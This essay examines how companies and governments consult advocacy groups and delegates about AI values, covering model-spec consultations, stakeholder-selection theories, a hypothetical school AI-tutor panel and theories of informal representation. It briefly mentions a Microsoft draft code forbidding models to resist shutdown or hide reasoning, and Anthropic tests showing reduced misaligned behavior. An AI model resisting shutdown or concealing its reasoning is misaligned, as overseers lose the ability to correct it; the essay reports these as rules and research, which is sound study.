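# Stakeholder Delegates and Advocacy Groups as Voices in AI Value Processes

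## How outside groups are asked what AI should value

An AI value process is any procedure in which a company, a government or an international body asks outsiders what AI systems should value, permit or refuse. The choices are often quite specific. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes the case of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants its models to write the plan and considers it a fault to ask the person to justify the venture first. An anti-smoking charity consulted on this case might want the chatbot to ask for that justification.

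Companies and governments ask outside groups what AI should value. Many of the people who answer are delegates, usually unelected, whom an organization has sent to speak for it and often for a much larger group whose members may never have heard of the organization. For example, a charity might speak for children, or a campaign group for everyone who uses the internet.

### Four kinds of process

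Several AI companies now publish the document that governs how their models should behave and ask for comments on it. OpenAI released the first version of its document, the Model Spec, in 2024. On 29 October 2026 it published a rewrite that groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

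So the company published first and asked afterwards. In March 2026, OpenAI had already described its procedure for the Model Spec. Any employee can comment on it or propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final wording. (OpenAI calls the members of this group "stakeholders", a word that normally covers anyone who can affect a decision or is affected by it.) Outsiders can contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and what the company calls "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". OpenAI credits this feedback with many changes since the first release, and there's no particular reason to doubt it. But outsiders can only give the staff reasons to change the text, which they can't approve or block themselves.

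The best-documented case of such a change is in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The paper reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with the Model Spec. The respondents answered as individuals and mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others.

On 14 September 2026, in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own models. Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Among other things, the code would forbid the models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, according to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models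 as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). Critics are better placed to influence a draft than a finished text because the company has not yet committed itself to the wording, but Microsoft still controls the draft and makes the final decision.

*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes months of talks between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes the talks "might inform" its training of Claude, including the content of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for the model. Anthropic does not promise to change the text.

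The talks have already affected Anthropic's research. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation repeatedly discussed how a mentor can serve as an external conscience for someone under pressure to act badly. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Anthropic found markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior on several internal tests, though it can't yet tell how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. The value of the scholars' idea did not depend on whether they represented anyone.

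Governments run more formal consultations. In 2024 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, asked academics, independent experts, industry, civil society, rightsholders and public authorities for views on a code of practice for the companies that make such models. *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the reply from the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, reproduces the invitation. The Office received 427 submissions, according to its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and independent experts it had appointed drafted the code.

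Much of the detail in AI regulation comes from technical standards committees, which write the specifications that engineers build to and auditors check against. One such committee, run jointly by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that go with the EU's AI Act. *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, notes that non-governmental organizations can vote directly in some standards work. No company in these examples gives outsiders that power. The report adds that outsiders may have little say over what a committee takes up if its discussions are held in private.

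The United Nations General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 so that governments and other interested parties could discuss the subject. The Dialogue can't impose rules on AI models.

Delegates with the same credentials can have very different amounts of influence, depending on when they join a process. Renaissance Numérique divides a decision into five stages: setting the agenda, drafting, validation (the formal approval), implementation and review. Participants in its 2024 workshops thought that civil society has plenty of room at the beginning, when anyone can campaign, and at the review, when anyone can publish a critical report, but much less at validation. OpenAI's October invitation falls at the review stage and Microsoft's during drafting, while a vote in a standards committee is validation.

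### Who takes part

The largest category is civil society, which consists of non-profit organizations independent of the state, such as charities, campaign groups and unions. Renaissance Numérique uses the term more broadly to include social movements, individuals, academics and whistleblowers. These people and groups have quite different reasons for expecting to be heard.

In one example from the same report, AI Forensics, which carries out technical investigations of algorithms, worked with Amnesty International to study how TikTok's recommendations might affect teenagers' health. They published their findings in November 2023, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. The investigators didn't need teenagers' permission, because the value of their findings depended on whether the evidence was sound. In another example, the American Civil Liberties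 Union, the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation, Mujeres Latinas en Acción and other groups sued the facial-recognition company Clearview AI in 2020 over privacy rights in Illinois. They sued on behalf of their members, clients and program participants, so their connection to those people is part of the case, and a judge or an opponent can reasonably ask about it.

Unions and industry associations can say most definitely whom they represent, because they have membership lists of workers or companies. Individual advocates have no such list. They might be researchers, parents whose child came to harm, or people who have become well known for caring about the subject. An organizer may treat one of them as speaking for thousands of people, even though no one chose them for that role.

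Voters did choose their elected officials, but only to represent one territory and mostly for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. An American senator has a mandate from one state, while a chatbot's rules apply to users in dozens of countries.

The last kind of participant is a member of a lottery-selected panel. Organizers draw ordinary people at random, usually balancing age, sex, education and region, and the panel learns about a question and makes recommendations. Belgium held such a panel during its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union. Renaissance Numérique records that the citizens spent three weekends on the risks of AI and possible responses to them. No panelist claims to speak for a group, though the panel as a whole may, based on how the organizers picked its members.

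The groups missing from a consultation may matter as much as those that take part. In a letter published in *Inviting Civil Society Into the AI Conversation* (Issues in Science and Technology), the executive director of a Quebec institute that studies inequality called the involvement of groups working with poor or vulnerable people "very marginal, at least in Quebec". The writer attributed this largely to money, since small groups need paid time to study an AI system, and researchers often ask them for unpaid contributions before letting them join a project. The letter also cites a survey in which 61% of responding Canadian charities said they didn't understand what AI could do in their sector. The letter dates from 2024 and describes one province, so it is limited evidence. Still, the problem is plausible, since a consultation questionnaire can run to dozens of pages and ask very precise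 questions, as Renaissance Numérique notes.

### Accepted, or deserving acceptance

Companies ask outsiders what AI should value, rather than relying only on philosophers they hire, partly because outsiders notice things that staff miss. The companies also give another reason. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence, in people or in models, doesn't settle which trade-offs to make when values conflict, and in presenting its survey it wrote that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. This is a concern about legitimacy, a word with two meanings that people often confuse.

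In the sociologist's sense, power is legitimate when the people subject to it believe it is rightful. Abiri (2026) takes this view in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, following Max Weber and the political theorist David Beetham. Researchers can measure legitimacy in this sense with a survey. In the philosopher's sense, power is legitimate when whoever holds it has a right to it, so that people *ought* to accept it. Establishing this requires an argument about how the holder got the power and how they use it, because a survey can only show what people believe.

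The public can accept a system that is wrongful, as happened with the automated system the Dutch tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. For years people accepted it as they normally accept the work of a government office in a stable democracy, and few outside the affected families questioned it. Then it emerged that the system discriminated, with nationality among the factors that could put a family under suspicion. The authority had wrongly ordered thousands of parents to repay large sums, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The revelations ended the public's acceptance, but the system had been wrongful all along.

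The gap can also run the other way. Abiri imagines a perfectly benevolent AI that faces a full-blown legitimacy crisis because the public doesn't recognize anyone's right to have set its goals. Social media is a precedent. Platforms let people reach enormous audiences cheaply, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should decide what everyone sees. This case isn't the exact reverse of the Dutch one, because being useful didn't mean the platforms deserved that power, and the doubters may well have been right.

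Abiri is skeptical of how much legitimacy companies can achieve alone. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons, much like a court. Abiri argues that this can justify *how* Meta moderates speech, but not why Meta should have such power over speech. Justifying that power requires rules written by a public, or a "credible substitute" for public authorship. Delegates from outside groups look like an obvious candidate for the substitute, because a company with users in most of the world has no electorate to consult but can consult many organizations that say they speak for parts of the public.

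The credibility of the substitute depends on whether the delegates offer arguments or represent other people's views. The anti-smoking charity might write to OpenAI, "We don't want chatbots helping to start tobacco companies." If OpenAI reads this as an argument, only its quality matters, and an anonymous letter with the same reasoning would deserve the same attention. If OpenAI gives it weight as the view of smokers, bereaved families or the public, it's fair to ask who "we" includes, whether they agree, and what they could do if they didn't.

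Most of the difficulty lies in that second reading. Delegates shouldn't be dismissed just because nobody elected them, since some of the people with most at stake, such as small children, can't vote for anyone. But not every "we" should be taken at face value either. It remains to be settled what entitles a delegate to say "we" on behalf of people who never chose them, and whether the delegate's answer should be enough to make a company reconsider a rule, tip a close decision, or stop one.

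## Who counts as a stakeholder

Before anyone can judge whether a delegate speaks for a group, someone has to decide which stakeholders to hear. The people who can affect a decision are often not the ones it affects most. A software company can influence a school's rules for its product by refusing to build what the school wants, but a nine-year-old who has to use the product every day has little influence over them.

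Researchers have proposed several tests for deciding whose claims take priority. The best known in management research predicts whom managers will listen to. Democratic theorists ask instead who is owed a say, and most would include either everyone a decision affects or only those it binds.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, argued that managers respond to three attributes of a party. It has power if it can get the firm to do something the firm wouldn't otherwise do, for example by withholding money. It has legitimacy, in the sociologist's sense, if people generally see its claim as proper. It has urgency if its claim matters a lot to it and can't wait. They predicted that managers would pay little attention to a party with one attribute, a moderate amount to a party with two, and the most to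 a party with all three.

This predicts what managers will do but doesn't justify it. A party with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power ranks below a party with all three attributes, even if the powerless party has far more to lose. The ranking can also change when what people stand to lose stays the same. If a parents' group gets its complaint into a national newspaper, the firm then has a reason to care. Much of what advocacy groups do is give power to people who have only a good claim.

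### Being affected and being bound

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to an open-access volume, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also pointed out that it has strange results. A friend of his in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affect them so much.

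Dahl was thinking of governments, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume also apply the principle to other organizations, such as companies and charities. So it could cover an AI company that decides what its models will refuse to do.

Under the all-subjected principle, only people bound by a decision have a claim to a say in it. The reasoning is that governments force people to obey, and people who must obey a rule should help make it. Someone whose lungs suffer from a factory across the border is affected by the neighboring country's pollution laws but isn't bound by them, so they have no claim to a say.

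The all-subjected principle is less restrictive than it looks. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), notes that states often claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Those laws bind people all over the world, so the principle would entitle all of them to a say. In other cases the principle seems too restrictive. The political theorist Mark Warren objects in the same volume that it ignores every harm that doesn't come from a command. This is a serious problem for AI, because a chatbot company doesn't command its users, who can close the app. On a strict reading, the principle gives them no say in the chatbot's rules.

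The all-affected principle includes too many people. Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken literally, it includes nearly everyone. If only the people a decision actually affects could vote on it, nobody could list the voters until the vote was over, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who votes. The list therefore has to include everyone whom any of the options would affect.

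But the options depend on who wrote the agenda, and writing the agenda is also a decision. If a school board considers only how an AI tutor should mark essays, the decision affects mainly pupils and teachers. If someone could have proposed scrapping the tutor and spending the money on school buses, the decision affects bus drivers too. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) says the principle has to cover all interests that would probably be affected by "any possible outcome of any possible agenda". Goodin accepts that, ideally, everyone would therefore have a vote on everything.

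Goodin also argues that including too many people does no harm, because if people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and won't change the result. This may be right for a large electorate, but not for a panel. If four of twelve panelists have nothing at stake, they take up a third of the seats, and their random votes could easily decide a close question.

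### Scaling influence to the stake

A natural answer is that people should have influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Warren limits this principle to essential interests, which are those that affect people's ability to develop their capacities and govern their own lives. These include education but not getting a seat at a sold-out film. People have a stronger claim to be included the more a decision affects these interests.

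In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, the philosophers Angell and Huseby (2020) propose weighting people's votes by how much they have at stake. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail, two to one. If votes are weighted by stake, and each person's stake in their own proposal is larger than the other two people's stakes in it combined, all three pass, and each person gets the proposal that matters most to them.

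One worry is that the rich would get extra votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby reply that having more money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a stronger interest. A small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their way of life could outweigh a billionaire who would lose an investment. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

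Warren thinks weighted votes are a mistake in politics, because citizens see an equal vote as recognition that they matter equally. Warren would keep votes equal and scale other kinds of influence. For example, parents can join a parent-teacher association, and people can speak at hearings, protest, go to court or have an advocacy group argue their case.

This disagreement matters less for a panel that decides only one kind of issue. Goodin points out that one person, one vote is fair when a government decides so many things that people's stakes roughly even out. A school board decides only about schools, so it might need to weight votes by stake. But stakes are hard to measure, because people have a reason to exaggerate when you ask how much they stand to lose.

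In Fung and Gray's *Autonomy, Affectedness, and Associations* (2024), the political theorist Clarissa Hayward describes critics who think decision makers owe affected outsiders only consideration, not a vote. AI companies offer roughly this when they invite comments, but outsiders usually can't check whether anyone considered their interests.

### Twelve seats on a school panel

Suppose a school authority wants a panel of twelve to set the rules for an AI tutor in its schools. The panel will decide whether the tutor can give pupils finished answers, who can read pupils' conversations with it, and whether its assessments count toward marks. Six parties want seats: the pupils who use the tutor, their parents, their teachers, the vendor, the school authority, and non-users, meaning pupils in the same classes whose families have refused the tutor.

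The management test ranks the parties, and the simplest way to turn that ranking into seats is to give each party one seat per attribute. The authority pays for the tutor, is legally responsible for the schools and has a start date to meet, so it gets three. The vendor controls the software, has a contract and needs an answer before its engineers begin work, so it also gets three. Teachers and parents get two each because they have legitimacy and some power, since teachers can refuse to cooperate and parents can withdraw consent, but their claims aren't urgent until something goes wrong. To a busy manager, pupils and non-users seem to have only legitimacy, so they get one each.

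The all-subjected principle gives seats to the groups that the panel's rules bind, which are pupils, teachers, the vendor and the authority. Being bound has no degrees, so each group gets three seats. Parents and non-users are not bound, so they get none.

All six parties qualify under the all-affected principle, and equal shares would give them two seats each. Scaling the shares requires judging how much each party stands to lose. Pupils have the most at stake because the rules affect their education and privacy, so they might get four seats. Teachers would get three, because the rules change their daily work and could override their professional judgment. Non-users would get two, because the school will compare their marks with those of pupils who had help. The vendor, the authority and the parents would get one each. Parents care a great deal, but mostly on behalf of their children, who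 are already represented.

| Party | Management test | All-subjected | All-affected, equal | All-affected, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School authority | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Vendor | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Teachers | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Parents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pupils | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Non-users | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Switching from the management test to the scaled all-affected test moves five of the twelve seats. The authority and the vendor lose two each and the parents lose one, while pupils gain three and teachers and non-users gain one each. The authority and the vendor, which buy and sell the tutor, hold half the seats under the management test and can block anything, while children hold half under the scaled test.

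The all-subjected result depends on how strictly we read "bound". Pupils have to go to school, but the vendor can turn down the contract. If only people who can't refuse count as bound, the vendor drops out, and pupils, teachers and the authority get four seats each.

The vendor's position under the all-affected principle is also uncertain. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* discusses a reading on which only burdens, not benefits, give someone a claim to be included. On that reading, a vendor that only hopes to sell more copies would have no claim to its seat, though it might have one if the rules forced it into an expensive redesign.

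The scaled numbers are the easiest to dispute. Someone who thinks the tutor threatens teachers' jobs would give teachers more seats. The right weights also vary by question, since pupils have the most at stake in who reads their conversations and teachers in marking. Angell and Huseby's approach would reweight the votes for each question and keep the membership the same.

Still, I expect most reasonable estimates to put pupils well above the vendor. The panel can get the vendor's knowledge by calling it as a witness, without giving it a vote. This answers the best argument for giving the vendor more seats, which is that a panel without that knowledge might write rules nobody can implement.

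It is also debatable which non-users count as stakeholders. Children in the next district might compete with these pupils for the same university places. Hayward discusses a similar problem in *Milliken v. Bradley*, the 1974 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools together with those of its suburbs. Chief Justice Burger worried that the plan would undermine local control over schools. Hayward argues that the district's boundary was a poor guide to who was affected, because segregation already crossed district lines, partly through housing policies that drew white families to the suburbs.

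Finally, somebody has to fill the pupils' seats. A sixteen-year-old could probably do it, but a six-year-old couldn't. For people who can't act for themselves, Goodin proposes a guardian who knows their interests and is willing to put them first. Parents could then return to the panel in the pupils' seats, but they'd have to argue for what the child needs even if they would prefer something else.

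A children's charity might also ask for those seats, but it would first have to deal with the objection that people unaffected by a decision shouldn't influence it. Fung and Gray describe this idea, which the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls the "exclusive face" of the all-affected principle. The charity's staff don't use the tutor, so any claim they have must come from the children, who may not have authorized them.

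### How developers choose

AI developers mostly choose stakeholders in a way that resembles the management test. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, including governments, international bodies and civil-society groups, but excluded companies' own guidance. Of the 29, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to shift decision-making power toward the people AI affects.

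The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one specific system that each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Of the respondents, 58% had involved typical end users and 23% had involved domain experts. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. For affected people who don't use the system, the figures were 32% and 11%. So at least about six in seven of those who said their system affected the public did not involve the public.

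Teams that expected to affect a group weren't significantly more likely to involve it. That test is weak for the public, since 4% of 130 is only about five people, but the gap is large enough to matter regardless of the test.

When Kallina and colleagues asked who decides which stakeholders to involve, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% named senior executives and 35% named the company's lawyers. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics. Companies tended to bring outsiders in late, to try out a prototype or test how easy the product was to use. None of the ten interviewees described users or affected non-users helping to decide what the system was for. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared mainly about bad press.

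The study probably makes developers look better than they are, because people who answer a survey about stakeholder involvement are likely to be interested in it. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and it covered many industries, so it is weak evidence about the few companies that build the leading chatbots. OpenAI, one of those companies, has surveyed the public about its models' behavior.

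Legal requirements seem to change whom developers listen to. Only 28% of respondents gave them as a reason for involving stakeholders, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed on its purpose with the communities it would affect. Under the management test, this would give those communities some of the power they lack.

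### Organizations standing in for residents

Sometimes the organizers do want to hear about the people affected, but invite organizations in their place. Many Dutch cities publish public registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's register and its entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits.

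Of the study's eight participants, four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates disputes between residents and the city, and two for civil-society organizations (the European Center for Not-for-profit Law and the Open State Foundation). None took part as a resident who had applied for benefits. Applicants are the most affected by Avola and are also bound by the decisions it informs, so they would have a strong claim to be included under either democratic principle.

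De Troya and colleagues chose intermediaries because people who have been wronged often need legal or technical expertise to prove it and get redress, even though they can recognize the wrong without it. Earlier research had also found that registers gave citizens too little information or were too technical for them.

In three-hour workshops, six of the participants added to a diagram of how the city runs and supervises Avola. The civil-society organizations' expertise was useful. Their staff listed ways to complain that the register didn't mention, such as going to the data protection authority, and asked who had carried out the risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of the software. One pointed out that the register presents the caseworker as the final decision maker but can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The researchers built on this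 to describe how a caseworker under time pressure might accept an error without checking and wrongly deny someone benefits.

The ombudsman's staff, who work most closely with individual complaints, added the least to the diagram. They said their work was about the human interest, and one said the only human connection in the diagram was the meeting between resident and caseworker. The researchers concluded that such diagrams are unlikely to address the concerns of affected citizens.

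The study gives good evidence that these organizations can find gaps in a city's paperwork. It gives very little evidence about whether they raised the problems that applicants would have raised, because it included no applicants for comparison. Even a few interviews with people who had been refused benefits would have helped show what the organizations missed.

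## When an advocate becomes a representative

Two civil-society organizations but no benefit applicants took part in the Dutch study of the welfare tool Avola. No one had elected the organizations to speak for applicants. Whether they represented applicants anyway depends on what a representative is, and is separate from whether they should have had the role.

*Political Representation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, associates the traditional view of representation with the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. On that view, a representative is someone a group authorizes to act in its name and can punish for acting badly, usually by voting them out. By that standard, most delegates in AI value processes represent nobody. But the traditional view doesn't explain what happens when a company hears from one charity and then writes that "carers told us" something. Several newer theories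 start from what people do when they claim to represent a group or treat someone else as its representative.

### A claim with five parts

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argued that representation is a claim people make rather than a fact that elections produce. In this scheme, a maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether its chatbot should answer questions about changing the dose of a prescription medicine. Many of these questions come from people looking after a sick relative at home, so the company opens a consultation, and a national carers' charity sends its policy director. The director writes, "Carers know what they're doing, and at three in the morning they need a straight answer."

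| Part | What it is | In the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever makes the claim | The policy director |
| Subject | Whoever the maker puts forward as the representative | The charity |
| Object | The group as the maker portrays it | Competent carers who need quick answers |
| Referent | The actual people | Everyone looking after a sick relative at home, including a fourteen-year-old who started last week |
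| Audience | Those who receive the claim and can accept or reject it | The company's staff, and any carers who read the submission |

The maker of a claim can be different from its subject. In one of Saward's examples, someone tells Western politicians that the singer Bono symbolizes the needs of countries deep in debt. In the consultation, the company itself becomes a maker if it announces that the charity "brought the voice of carers" to its rules. Its audience is journalists, regulators and the public, and it has an obvious reason to want them to believe the claim.

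Saward compares the gap between object and referent to the one between a Rembrandt self-portrait and Rembrandt himself. The director's portrait of carers is one of several plausible ones. Someone else could portray them as exhausted and likely to misread a dose, which would be a reason for the chatbot to refuse. So the portrait the company accepts nearly determines which rule it will choose.

Carers can dispute the portrait, which Saward calls reading the claim back. But they have to hear about it first, which is hard if the company keeps submissions confidential. Some may not think of themselves as carers. A man who sorts his wife's pills every evening may think he's just being a husband until he reads one of the charity's leaflets. Saward thinks claims like the charity's can silence people, because someone else is now talking in their place, but that they also give people an identity from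 which to object.

Fossen points out in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) that Saward's scheme conflates two relations. When a lawyer represents a client before the court, the relation is between two parties. When the lawyer represents the client *as* an innocent bystander, the relation is between three things: the lawyer's statement, the client and the description. The company's staff should keep these relations separate. They could accept that the charity acts for carers but doubt its description of them, perhaps because most questions about doses come from people in their first month of caring. Or they could accept the same description from a nurse who doesn't act for carers.

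### The audience decides

Saward thinks no claim to represent a group is ever settled, because someone can always contest it. The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld gave a simpler answer in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one.

Rehfeld wanted a concept that could explain why Edward Kennedy was the representative of Massachusetts in 1984 and Rehfeld's mother, Beverly, was not. On the audience view, it was because the US Senate recognized Kennedy and not her. The Senate's rule was to accept whoever won the state's election, so the traditional view agrees in this case. The two views disagree when the audience uses another rule. If the United Nations seats a dictator's envoy, then on the audience view the envoy represents that country there, even though its people had no say. An AI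 company also has some rule for choosing whom to hear, such as inviting the largest organization in each field, though it may never have written the rule down.

In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin (2024) develops the idea for people who hold no office. Salkin defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on a matter of public concern, although no one chose them through an organized procedure. Martin Luther King Jr. and Greta Thunberg are examples. So is a neighbor who makes a personal complaint at a council meeting, if the council treats it as the whole neighborhood's complaint.

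Salkin describes four ways an audience can confer this status. In ascription, the audience treats someone's words as the group's own, as the company does if it writes "carers told us" when only the charity did. In credibility conferral, it treats someone as a credible source on what the group values or wants. In testimonial reliance, it actually uses their word to work out what the group wants. For example, the staff might ask the charity whether carers prefer long or short answers, and design the chatbot accordingly. In invitation, it asks someone to stand in for the group when the group's interests are at stake, perhaps by offering the charity "the carers' seat" on a panel. The staff can do all of this without thinking of the charity as a representative.

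An audience can confer representative status on someone without the group's authorization, and the group may never have heard of the person. This status gives the person the power to influence what the audience believes about the group. Someone can also formally represent one group and informally represent another. Martin Luther King Jr. formally represented the Montgomery Improvement Association, which ran the city's bus boycott, and informally represented Black residents of Montgomery in general.

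### Invited, conscripted and copied

King's case shows how much depends on who invites an advocate to speak. On the fourth day of the boycott, in December 1955, he and other leaders met city officials. The mayor asked, "Who is the spokesman?" Everyone looked at King, and the mayor told him to make his statement. Salkin's *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021) opens with this example of how an audience makes someone a representative.

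Six weeks later, the mayor tried to pick easier opponents. He met three little-known Black ministers from outside King's organization and announced a settlement reserving ten seats at the front for white passengers and ten at the back for Black passengers. In the 2021 article, Salkin argued that the mayor didn't himself make the ministers representatives, because he was only pretending to believe they were in order to convince others. The 2024 book defines conferral by how an audience treats someone, so the mayor's pretense seems to matter less. Either way, a company that invites a friendly charity for show can persuade the press that it has heard from the group the charity is supposed to represent.

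Salkin accepts that this leaves groups with representatives they wouldn't have chosen and can't remove. One objection is that the theory gives audiences too much power at the group's expense. Salkin replies that audiences already have this power and the theory only describes it. This seems right, since a company's staff can ignore an organization that every carer supports, whether or not philosophers call it a representative.

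The same reasoning applies to an organization that the company overlooks. Suppose the company means to invite the largest carers' organization but misses it through a clerical error. Salkin would say that the company made a mistake, but that the organization didn't become an informal representative in that consultation, because no one there treated it as one. The company's own rule picks out the organization, but she would say that this isn't enough to make it the carers' representative.

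An audience can also make someone a representative who doesn't want the role or doesn't know they have it, which Salkin calls conscription. The writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, whom reviewers kept describing as the leading voice of Black America, said, "I didn't ask for a crown." Salkin thinks Rehfeld and Saward miss such cases because they assume that a representative has in some way taken on the role.

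Salkin's main example is an invented student called Ambor, one of the few Black students at an elite American university. When a seminar turns to growing up Black in the United States, her fourteen white classmates all look at her, although they know she grew up in Jamaica. Salkin thinks the classmates are wrong, but says Ambor still represents Black Americans in that room because her answer will shape what her classmates think of Black Americans.

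In an AI value process, someone with a striking story may become a representative without agreeing to it. Suppose a woman posts online that a company's chatbot told her to double her mother's sedative. The post spreads, and the company's staff start citing it in meetings as "what carers are worried about". She may never find out. If she does, she can say that she speaks only for herself, but she will remain a representative for as long as her audience treats her as one.

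The status also holds only for a particular audience and context. The company may treat the charity as the carers' voice on medicines, but a regulator doesn't have to, and the company needn't do the same on data privacy. In practice, however, audiences copy each other. Salkin warns that this can repeat the first audience's mistakes and keep out people with new perspectives. An organization that one AI company has consulted is an easy choice for the next, so the first invitation may matter more than it seems at the time.

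### A test for audiences

Representatives have duties to the people they speak for, but Salkin thinks audiences have duties too, starting with noticing that they are an audience. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin argues that an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only if it has concluded that:

1. it is reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group in this context;
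2. the person is willing to do it;
3. the person has the group's authorization, or would have it;
4. there is no presumption against treating them this way, or the audience has rebutted it.

Members of a dominant group sometimes assume that any member of a subordinated group can speak for all of it.

Suppose the AI company is choosing between the woman with the viral post and the charity. The woman knows a lot about one patient and perhaps nothing about other carers. She has agreed to describe what happened to her, but not to speak for other carers. None of them has authorized her, and the company has no reason to think they would. If the staff thought of her mainly because she was the only Black carer they had come across, the presumption applies too. She fails the test as a spokesperson, but the company can still hear her as a witness to what its chatbot did.

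The charity does better. If it runs a helpline, it probably knows what carers ask about medicines at night, and it has shown it's willing by applying to take part. Authorization is harder to establish. In a variant of Salkin's example, Ambor is the elected president of the Black Student Association. The election is evidence of what the association's voting members want, but not of what all the university's Black students want. The charity's membership likewise isn't evidence of what all carers want.

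The company can't observe what carers *would* authorize, but it can look for evidence. It could send the charity's submission to a few hundred carers, including many who aren't members, and ask whether they want the charity to speak for them on this. If most say yes, the charity has a good case for representing carers on medicines. That case would still fail for teenage carers if they hardly ever call the helpline.

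Salkin admits that the conditions are hard to meet. A company that applied them strictly would recognize few spokespeople, though it could still learn a lot from everyone else.

Because the audience applies the test to one candidate at a time, three carers' charities might all pass, and the company could still invite only the one that agrees with it. Salkin considers some motives objectionable in every case, such as wanting to look concerned or to avoid dealing with the group directly, but none of the four conditions concerns motives. The company could largely avoid the problem by inviting all three charities, since a group can have any number of informal representatives.

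### Speaking for, speaking about and giving advice

A company may not need the test if it consults people only for what they know, but sharing knowledge about a group is hard to separate from representing it. Saward quotes the philosopher Linda Alcoff, who argues that people who speak *about* others also represent them, because they tell the listener what those others need and who they are. In Fossen's terms, they portray the group without necessarily acting for it. Expert advice that concerns only what a system does may do neither.

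One way to tell an advocate from a representative is to ask what would happen if the group disagreed. Suppose a sociologist who has interviewed 200 delivery couriers testifies to a government committee about the harms of AI systems that assign couriers jobs.

An advocate who says "Sixty of the 200 ran a red light last month to protect their rating" is speaking about couriers, and their disapproval wouldn't make the claim false. "Penalizing couriers who refuse night jobs will cause more crashes" is expert advice, and could be correct even if every courier liked the penalties. "Couriers want to see the pay before they accept a job" is also a claim about couriers, but it describes their opinion, so it is false if most of them disagree.

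Then the chair asks, "Would they settle for lower pay if they got fixed hours?" If the sociologist answers, "Yes, they would," and the committee takes this as the couriers' agreement, the sociologist has spoken for them. If the couriers disagree, the sociologist has not only testified inaccurately but also made a concession without the right to make it. Salkin holds that informal representatives can make concessions for a group only if the group has authorized them. A safer answer would be, "Of the 200, 140 told me they'd take that trade, but you should ask the couriers."

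Expertise doesn't protect researchers from being conscripted as representatives, and may make it more likely. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* gives the example of a sociologist who spends years studying how tornado damage affects a neighborhood. After repeated invitations to forums, the sociologist gradually becomes the neighborhood's spokesperson and may remain so for years. A resident whom a news anchor stops for a comment might have the role for only one interview. Salkin thinks researchers can often refuse the role's duties because it intrudes on their work, but that refusing is harder to justify if they accept personal benefits from the role, such as a lucrative book deal.

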